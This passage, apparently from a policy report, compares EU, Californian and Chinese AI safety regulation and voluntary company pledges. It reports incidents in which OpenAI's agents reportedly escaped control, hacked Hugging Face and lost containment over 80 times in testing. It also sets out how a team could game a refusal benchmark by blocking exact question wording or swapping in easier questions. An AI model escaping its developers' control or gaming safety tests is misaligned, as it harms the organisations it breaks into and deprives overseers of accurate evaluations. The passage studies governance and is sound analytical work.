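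OpenAI may not have missed a deadline, because the code's deadlines depend on the harm done and nobody has shown that the agents on the wiki caused any measurable harm. A company that accepted the purpose of incident reporting would probably have told the regulator promptly anyway, since agents secretly exchanging messages are a sign that more serious incidents may follow. The filing date would show whether OpenAI reported promptly. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about what the company will change.

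Other incidents may remain hidden. The AI Office's panel of 60 independent experts held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, and Euronews reported that the experts were concerned that many incidents go unreported. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that companies might keep quiet because public reports can bring hostile press coverage. If a company that reports an incident is treated worse than one that hides it, even managers who accept the reporting rule will have a reason not to follow it.

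OpenAI did pause development and testing of its most advanced models for two weeks and tighten its security and monitoring, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks is a real sacrifice when competitors keep working, and few published frameworks had specified what would trigger a pause. But the pause followed a public scandal, and OpenAI could expect regulators and courts to examine its response, as they did when California later sued the company. Either concern for safety or fear of the consequences would explain the pause.

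### Telling acceptance from fear of fines

The simplest evidence would be the dates on which companies filed incident reports. Fear of fines would not easily explain prompt reports filed before August 2026 about incidents that outsiders were unlikely to discover. If companies began reporting such incidents only after the AI Office gained its powers, the threat of fines would be the more likely reason. The Commission has these dates and could publish them without revealing how the models work.

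Investigators would also need to find incidents independently and check how many the companies had reported. This is difficult while the AI Office relies on what companies say about themselves. In November three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, told EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. According to Uuk, they want the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results.

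If the Commission or a court decides that the Act does not cover unreleased models, the dispute over testing could help show whether signatories keep to the code without the threat of fines under the Act. Their promise in the code would remain. A company that kept up its monitoring and still reported escapes would show some acceptance of the rule, although it could still fear lawsuits from the organisations its agents had broken into.

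Meta is another comparison because it did not sign the code but faces the same fines as the signatories. If independent evaluators found over several years that signatories contained their models better than Meta did, fear of fines alone could not explain the difference. The evaluators would still have to account for how careful each company was before July 2025.

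## California's law requiring developers to follow their own safety frameworks

California gives AI companies a larger part in writing their safety rules than China or the EU does. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. The state can seek a fine from a developer that doesn't follow its framework. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI.

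California's law resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, but no state agency has to approve a developer's safety framework, so the developer decides how much to promise.

### Who must do what

The signed text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report with each new model and report serious incidents, but the law's penalty clause names only large ones.

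A framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including the capability thresholds it uses to identify dangerous models, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. All ten concern "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An incident counts only if the model contributed in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

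Large developers have four main reporting duties:

| Subject | Duty | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Review it every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days | The public |
| New model | Summarise the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | The public |
| Internal use of models | Summarise risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
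| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in urgent cases |

Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

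The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They can tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a serious danger or a breach of the law, and the company may not punish them for it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must offer an internal channel for anonymous reports and share those reports with directors every quarter. The EU code's drafters removed a similar promise not to retaliate from their text.

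Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $15 million. The state's justice department estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year for its work under the law, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

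### The bill that failed

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the earlier bill would have required safety protocols before training began, the ability to shut a model down and independent audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and created a state board to oversee developers. If a model caused harm, a first penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, that would be $20 million, or 20 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

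Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and was not based on enough evidence about what AI systems could do. He then set up a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Its June 2025 report recommended incident reporting, whistleblower protections and openness about companies' safety practices.

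SB 53 followed both this advice and companies' existing practice. In the law's findings, legislators wrote that major developers had voluntarily established safety frameworks as "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. The bill's supporters argued that its requirements were minimal compared with what companies already did. Industry thus supplied the basic form of the rule before anyone drafted it, much as managers' policies became part of civil rights law in Edelman's account.

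### Who supported SB 53 and what changed

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The Senate's September 2025 list of supporters also includes trade unions, the University of California and some small technology companies. All eight listed opponents, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, represent businesses. No large AI developer appears on either list, though Anthropic publicly endorsed the bill that month. A company can also let its trade association oppose a bill publicly instead of doing so itself.

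In August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had already committed to both. The final law gives companies much less. Signing the EU code does not count as compliance, and the Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal rule in place of California's only for incident reporting and only if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. A company that chooses this option and then breaks the federal rule also breaks California's law.

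Other parts of the bill changed between July and September:

| Subject | July 2025 bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the framework | Tests and safeguards "in specific detail" | How the company "approaches" ten topics |
| Following the framework | "Implement" it, with an unspecified penalty | "Implement" and "comply with" it, with a penalty of up to $1 million |
| Outside audits | Committee proposed yearly audits from 2030 | None |
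| Risk assessments for internal use | Published | Confidential summary to the state |
| Scale of catastrophic harm | More than 100 people, or more than $1 billion | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
| Loss of control that counts as an incident | Causes death, injury or damage to money or property rights | Causes death or injury |
| Protected whistleblowers | All employees | Employees who manage the risk of critical incidents |

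Most of these changes favoured developers. But the duty to comply with the framework became more explicit, and the lower casualty figure brought more risks under the law.

Some of the changes match industry's objections. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, complained that the bill required an "impractical level of detailed planning", and legislators removed the words "in specific detail" from the final law. The association also called the evasion of human control too abstract a risk to regulate, but legislators kept that risk in the law. The association's letter is an imperfect guide to the final negotiations, because in it the association also objected to a threshold based on computing costs that was no longer in the July bill. Legislators had reason to soften the bill even without lobbying, since the governor who had vetoed SB 1047 would decide whether to sign this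 one.

The narrower definition of an incident mattered within a year. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody reported a death or injury, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The intrusion would therefore count as a critical safety incident only under the law's remaining category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must also materially increase catastrophic risk and must not come from a test designed to provoke it. The earlier July bill would have applied more easily, because it covered any loss of control that caused damage to money or property rights.

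### The incentive to promise less

Companies that write their own enforceable rules have a reason to write weak ones. Suppose two developers have each finished a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Developer A promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will put 500 dangerous requests to every model before release, and that the company will hold back any model that answers more than five. Developer B promises to "consider" outside testing. A competitor then announces a launch date, and both companies release their models without outside testing.

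| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | 500 requests, with no more than five answered | "Consider" outside testing |
| Conduct | No outside test | No outside test, after a short meeting about it |
| What the state must prove | That the test did not take place | That nobody considered a test |
| Likely result | A breach, with a penalty of up to $1 million | No breach |

Both models pose the same danger to the public, but only Developer A, which made the more useful promise, is liable. At the next yearly review, its lawyers may suggest replacing that promise with one like Developer B's.

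The size of the penalty limits this incentive. A company deciding whether to keep a precise promise could estimate its cost like this:

expected penalty = chance of breaking the promise × chance that the state proves it × penalty

If Developer A thinks it has a 10% chance of breaking the promise and the state has a 50% chance of proving a breach, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $50,000. A company with more than $500 million in revenue would be unlikely to rewrite its safety policy to save $50,000. Its lawyers would probably worry more about bad publicity and other plaintiffs using a proven breach against the company.

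By the same arithmetic, the penalty does little to deter a breach. If Developer A would lose $20 million in sales by waiting a month for the test, skipping the test would save it money even if it were certain to pay the maximum penalty for one violation. Running the test anyway would be some evidence of internalization, although the company might be protecting its reputation.

Other parts of the law discourage vagueness. Developer B must still describe how it uses outside assessors and sets capability thresholds, and the attorney general could argue that a promise to "consider" testing doesn't meet that requirement. Developer B would also risk violating the ban on misleading statements if it advertised its testing as rigorous. Developer A can't weaken its framework quietly, since it must publish the new version and justify the change.

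### Whether frameworks became vaguer

It is still unclear whether companies made their frameworks vaguer or firmer once the state could enforce them. Vague wording in a 2026 framework does not prove that the law caused it, because nearly all the frameworks in the December 2025 review of 12 companies were already vague about acceptable risk a month before the law took effect.

A fair test would compare each company's last framework from 2025 with its later versions, clause by clause. Researchers could count how many figures and deadlines disappeared and how often "will" became "may". They would have to include every safety policy the company publishes, because a company might keep an ambitious general policy but make fewer promises in the document it writes to comply with the law. OpenAI, for example, has both its Preparedness Framework and its newer Frontier Governance Framework.

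The EU code complicates the comparison, because it also requires frameworks and most of the leading American developers signed it only months before California's law took effect. Meta refused to sign. If its framework became vaguer while the signatories' frameworks did not, the EU's requirements for detail may have offset the incentive to be vague under California's law, although one company would be weak evidence.

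Because California's law requires every large developer to write a framework, researchers also can't compare large developers that wrote their own rules with similar ones that did not.

### An alleged breach

In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the claim and said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework.

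The watchdog could not take the claim to court under SB 53, because only the attorney general can. To win, the state would have to show what OpenAI's framework promised for a model in that category and that the company did not do it. The watchdog would have had much less to check if the framework had no risk categories, which is the problem with Developer B's framework.

### The state's suit against OpenAI

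Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, in California's best-known action against an AI developer. The suit does not appear to rest mainly on SB 53. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and "unlawful" can include breaking another statute. A breach of SB 53 could therefore still form part of the case, but the suit is not clear evidence that California has begun to enforce SB 53.

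One allegation closely resembles a breach of SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing models despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain them. To prove a breach of SB 53, the state would need to show that those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it can instead argue that OpenAI misled the public by describing safeguards it did not maintain.

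The older laws also offer different remedies. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. But the state is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company far more than a fine.

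Bonta's office had announced its investigation in September. That month, the attorney general said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). The complaint accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

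The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. This gap alone does not show that OpenAI broke SB 53's reporting rule, since many of the incidents may have been too minor to require a report. The public also can't check which ones OpenAI reported to the state, because the law keeps incident reports confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymized yearly totals in 2027. If the state's figures are right, OpenAI told the public about no more than a third of the incidents it knew of, which is weak evidence that it had accepted openness as a norm.

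OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. Its spokesperson told Boone (2026) that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with the attorney general's office (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

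Three months before the suit, OpenAI had asked California to make SB 53 stricter. *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the company, which had opposed the bill in 2025, proposed monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation and stronger cybersecurity rules. The July attack may have convinced its managers that the law had a gap. They may also have wanted competitors to pay for precautions that OpenAI now had to take anyway, or hoped to improve the company's standing with the state, which was about to investigate it. OpenAI could show that it accepted the rule by giving the attorney general the full list of incidents and adopting the proposed monitoring without waiting for the legislature.

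## Voluntary safety pledges by American, European and Chinese companies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, many AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks, before California or the EU required it. That December, 17 Chinese companies signed a similar pledge. No regulator could punish a company for breaking either pledge, so the signatories' later conduct helps show how far companies keep voluntary promises. The pledges also allow an unusually close comparison between political systems, because they appeared seven months apart, share some of their wording and have one original signatory in common, the Beijing developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

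### Who convened the pledges

The first pledge was American, announced by the White House in July 2023. It contained eight commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased models from theft and report what their models could and could not do. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

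The British and South Korean governments organised the Seoul pledge and announced 16 signatories, including Anthropic, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral and Samsung. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, although the organisers had approached others. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

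CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, drafted the Chinese pledge and issued it through the AI Industry Alliance, a consortium that the ministry guides.

Companies faced different kinds of pressure to sign. Two governments and the press would have noticed if a large developer had stayed out of the Seoul pledge, but the developer had little reason to fear a law. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of four developers had not yet given Britain's AI safety institute the access to unreleased models they had agreed to at the previous summit. Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments, and officials replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

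Chinese companies had more reason to expect regulation. According to Singer, the same alliance produced recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company could therefore have seen the 2024 pledge as an early version of a future rule and signed it to stay on good terms with the ministry.

### The promises compared

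The table compares *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) with *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds both texts.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one by the next summit, in February 2025 | Set up a safety team and risk procedures, with no promise to publish a framework |
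| Limits on risk | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain them with examples | Set "realistic" baselines for safety risk |
| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy a model if its risk cannot be kept below the thresholds | No promise |
| Testing | Assess severe risks before release and, where appropriate, during training | Test before each release or update, including for reliability in areas such as health care and law |
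| Security | Protect unreleased models from theft | Protect training data, user data and infrastructure |
| Open-source models | No specific promise | Take "appropriate" safety measures |
| Openness | Report publicly on how the company keeps the pledge, and share more with its home government | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks |
| Outside checks | Explain what part outsiders have in checking the company | Accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", with no procedure |

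Singer concludes from identical language in the two texts that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one. But the Chinese drafters left out the most demanding part, the thresholds and the promise to stop. Singer suggests that the government wanted AI to boost the economy and did not want to appear to overregulate. The Chinese text is more detailed about data and infrastructure, which matter to every company that uses AI, not only those building the most powerful models.

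The omission makes the Chinese pledge harder to break. Anyone could check in February 2025 whether a Seoul signatory had published a framework, but it is much harder for an outsider to show that a Chinese signatory's baselines are not "realistic".

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

Some of the most prominent Seoul signatories already had safety frameworks when they pledged to publish them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and says the policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar documents (Anthropic, 2026). For these companies, the Seoul pledge at most made an existing practice harder to abandon.

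Meta and xAI are better evidence that the pledge had an effect. Meta published its first framework in February 2025, days before the deadline. xAI had only a draft by then and published a final version in August. Both may also have been preparing for the EU's code.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) assessed how far five signatories, including Meta and xAI, had implemented their published frameworks. The institute rated two as substantially implemented, based on the companies' own survey answers. It rated another as in progress and could not tell how far the other two companies had implemented theirs.

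Z.ai missed the deadline and still had not published a framework in June 2026, two years after signing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Mistral a failing grade for safety frameworks and urges it to publish a full one. DeepSeek and Alibaba also lacked frameworks, but they had signed only the Chinese pledge, which did not require one.

### Follow-up in China

The Chinese organisers, unlike the White House, set up a way for companies to report on their promises. In July 2025, 18 companies used a dedicated website to describe how they were carrying out the pledge. CAICT (2026), in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research Report on AI Safety Governance"), counts 43 "typical practices" among these disclosures, on subjects such as safety teams, testing methods and emergency plans. It also reports that the number of signatories had grown to 22.

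These figures show that companies took part in the reporting, but not that they changed their practices. A company chooses which practices to describe, and may have adopted them long before signing. CAICT, the source of the figures, is also close to the companies. It drafted the pledge, and its report thanks three signatories, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, for their support. CAICT itself recommends third-party testing to verify the disclosures.

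CAICT and several research institutes presented a revised version of the pledge in Shanghai that same month. It added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and a promise to guard against the misuse of AI in high-risk settings. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes this as marginally more emphasis on frontier risks. However, CAICT's published text of the new version no longer mentions the "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots that companies had promised to study in 2024. That phrase was the pledge's only reference to AI that escapes control.

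AI Frontiers also reports that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from this second round. The members of a research network launched the new text, which lists no company as a signatory, so DeepSeek's absence does not show that it refused to sign or withdrew from the first pledge.

The revised pledge seems to have been meant partly for foreigners. The Chinese version calls such commitments key to winning society's trust, while the English version beside it refers to the trust of "the international community". CAICT's announcement adds that foreign participants at the conference praised the companies' efforts. This is some evidence of legitimation, although a government can want both foreign approval and safer companies.

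In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed another pledge through the alliance, this time on the safety of AI agents. According to AI Safety in China, they did so before the agent software OpenClaw spread rapidly in China and security agencies began warning about it. The alliance then collected good practices from cloud providers and tested their security. CAICT does not name the companies whose agents it tests, so outsiders cannot check whether the 13 signatories did better than others.

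### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed the American pledge. They divided its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders try to make its models misbehave. Two researchers scored every company separately on every indicator and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team settled the remaining cases. They used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024:

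score = indicators supported by the company's published evidence ÷ 30

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed a year later than the first group. The average was 53%.

This method penalises secrecy as much as inaction. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the others and still score zero on them. Suppose three companies differ in how much they do and how much they disclose:

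| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators it meets | 24 | 24 | 15 |
| Indicators it documents in public | 24 | 12 | 15 |
| Score | 80% | 40% | 50% |

Company B does as much as Company A but gets half the score, and ranks below Company C, which does much less.

The problem is worst for the security of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Eleven companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the individual company scores it describes average 17%.) A company with excellent security has good reason not to publish the details, because they could help thieves. Some of the 11 also had few models of their own to protect.

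The scoring could be too generous as well. Companies averaged 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made no such products automatically passed. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with two charities, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on safety frameworks, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Taking part may have made companies more careful, but the gap could also reflect size, since the forum's six members were among the largest AI developers and had the most staff to write reports. Membership itself also helped companies earn one of the indicators, which accounted for about three points of the 34-point gap. The first seven companies to sign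 the pledge scored higher than the next eight, at 69% against 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledge already suited the early signatories' business practices, so their higher scores may not be an effect of signing.

Their study has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show whether any company changed its conduct because it signed.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index also covers Chinese companies. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades. The table shows overall grades from the December 2025 and summer 2026 editions, along with the summer 2026 grades for two of the six areas. The grades for current harms are based largely on how models perform in safety tests.

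| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | D− | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− | C− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | C− | No |
| xAI | D | F | D | F | No |
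| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F | No |

All five companies that answered the survey ranked above the four that did not. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives graders evidence they would otherwise lack. xAI had answered every earlier survey, and its grade fell from a D to an F the first time it did not. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

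Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud do better when the grade depends less on documents. Both scored below Meta for safety frameworks but above Meta, xAI and Mistral for current harms. The current harms grade is an imperfect check because it also covers privacy, past incidents and military use.

The index's indicators for voluntary cooperation include signing the Seoul pledge and the EU code, but not the Chinese pledge. To reduce this kind of bias, the institute gave its graders a summary of Chinese regulation. The summary may have helped the Chinese companies, since the institute says their ratings largely reflect the rules they operate under rather than their own safety leadership.

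Small changes between editions mean little because the institute added two indicators in 2026, one grader joined the panel, and each grader decides how to weight the indicators.

### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic's February 2026 change to its Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of a company reconsidering a demanding promise. The original policy required Anthropic to have stronger safeguards in place before its models reached each new level of dangerous ability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not provide these safeguards in time.

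Anthropic had met one of these requirements. In May 2025 it introduced stronger protections for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, including software that blocks dangerous requests and answers. The company says the policy pushed it to develop these protections, and that it could do so at reasonable cost.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is largest for AI that could greatly speed up research, for example by fitting two years of recent AI progress into one. The policy recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that even the most powerful states could not steal it or use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, close monitoring of its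 AI development, and reports reviewed by outside experts. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others that the danger was real. The American government had become more interested in competition than in safety. One company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". It also argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

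An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken a promise, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Other developers can also now ask why they should accept a limit that Anthropic would not.

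*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. This is a fair answer to the charge of deception, but it means the original promise was weaker than it sounded. The Seoul pledge has a similar weakness. Signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control, with no exception for competition, but they could change their approach if they publicly explained why, as Anthropic did.

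Anthropic acknowledges that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while others went ahead. It therefore changed the promise before having to choose between keeping and breaking it. On the question of internalization, this is evidence that Anthropic would not accept the expected consequences of pausing alone, but it does not show that the company had stopped caring about the risks. Anthropic also rejected the easier option of defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them. That would have kept the promise on paper, as in Edelman's account of symbolic compliance.

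The new policy also adds some duties. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts must review the reports in certain circumstances. It must publish safety goals and grade its own progress toward them, though it does not treat the goals as firm commitments. Outsiders will therefore learn more about what Anthropic does, but they will have fewer firm promises to hold it to.

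### Other developers and the promise to pause

The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and that some companies have made such promises conditional on what competitors do. One of its graders called this a "moving goalpost". The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so its judgment that these changes are a retreat needs checking against successive versions of each company's framework.

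The same companies made their frameworks fuller in other ways as legal deadlines approached in the EU and the United States. Google DeepMind, for example, added sections on manipulation and on the risks of using models inside the company. Developers were describing more of their safety work while promising less about when they would stop. The laws encourage fuller descriptions but do little to prevent weaker promises, since California lets each company decide how much to promise. Anthropic also keeps a separate framework for legal compliance, so it could revise its voluntary policy without necessarily changing the promises the state can enforce.

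By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each said they supported having the option to slow or pause AI development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. All three made this depend on other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

Companies sometimes make sacrifices that they have not pledged to make. OpenAI, under public pressure, paused for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract earlier in 2026 because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model, though that dispute concerned autonomous weapons and surveillance rather than the risks covered by the Seoul pledge. A company may therefore do more or less than its framework says.

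No Chinese company has faced a comparable test, because none promised in its pledge to stop. Chinese signatories had no such promise to weaken, so their steadier record on this point is not evidence of greater commitment.

### Political system, market position and measurement

Comparing Z.ai and Mistral is the best way to check whether political system explains which companies kept the Seoul pledge. Z.ai is Chinese and Mistral is French, but neither had published a full framework two years after signing. Both are much smaller than OpenAI or Google, and may have had fewer people to write one and less public pressure to do so. Two companies are too few to be conclusive, but their record fits an explanation based on market position better than one based on political system. The low grades of xAI, an American company, also count against a simple division between China and the West.

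The political system seems to have had more influence on what companies promised in the first place. A think tank under the Chinese industry ministry wrote a pledge without thresholds or a duty to stop. Alibaba could easily afford to write a framework but has not published one. Chinese developers already have to pass the state's filing tests before launching a chatbot, and may see little reason to write a second set of rules. The Future of Life Institute's graders call this deference to the government "complete passivity" in planning for very advanced AI. A Chinese manager might reply that deciding which risks matter most is the government's job.

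The two scoring methods probably exaggerate the gap between American and Chinese companies, since both reward publication and the index does not count the Chinese pledge as voluntary cooperation. They cannot explain the whole gap, because Z.ai answered the survey but did not publish the framework it had promised in Seoul, which is a broken promise under any scoring method.

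## How written rules reach engineers inside AI companies

A company that signs a pledge or helps draft a standard still has to get its engineers to act on it. The people it sends to a drafting committee are often standards specialists, lawyers or policy staff, whose job is to negotiate texts and deal with regulators. Outsiders can rarely check who attended, since even China's lists of drafting units name organisations, not employees. After months of argument, a lawyer on the committee may accept that a safety test matters, but the company's model will change only if the colleagues who choose its training data and set its launch date also act on the test.

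### From a clause to a release decision

Several departments handle a clause before it affects a model. Legal or policy staff interpret it, an evaluation team turns it into a test, and managers decide what happens if the model fails. The clause may become a target that researchers train the model to meet, a test that the model must pass before launch (a release gate), or a form that someone fills in after managers have decided to launch.

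These outcomes can look the same on paper. One example is China's refusal test, which has a pass mark of 95% on 300 questions. Suppose a chatbot refuses 279 of them, or 93%, a week before launch. It needs six more refusals, and the team has several ways to get them:

| What the team does | Score on the company's questions | Likely score on 300 new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains the model to recognise the kind of request it missed | 95% | About 95% |
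| Blocks the exact wording of six missed questions | 95% | About 93% |
| Replaces six missed questions with easier ones | 95% | About 93% |

The company can report 95% in all three cases, and the manager who signs the report may not know which method the team used. Updating the questions every month makes it less useful to block their exact wording, but the company also writes the new questions.

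Some rules reach product teams quickly. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) reports that Alibaba took the agent features of its Qwen chatbot offline until it could work out how to comply with China's new rules on human-like AI. ByteDance then announced the same for its chatbot, Doubao. Both acted around the start of July, before the rules took effect on the 15th. Someone at each company had the authority to withdraw a product for legal reasons. The withdrawals do not show whether the engineers agreed with the rules, since the companies may have acted only to avoid a penalty.

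### What practitioners report

Most research on how companies apply such rules concerns "responsible AI", a term that covers fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who do this work. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched computer science databases and broader ones, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept only peer-reviewed research, published up to August 2025, that questioned or observed people in industry, which excluded papers that only tested a tool.

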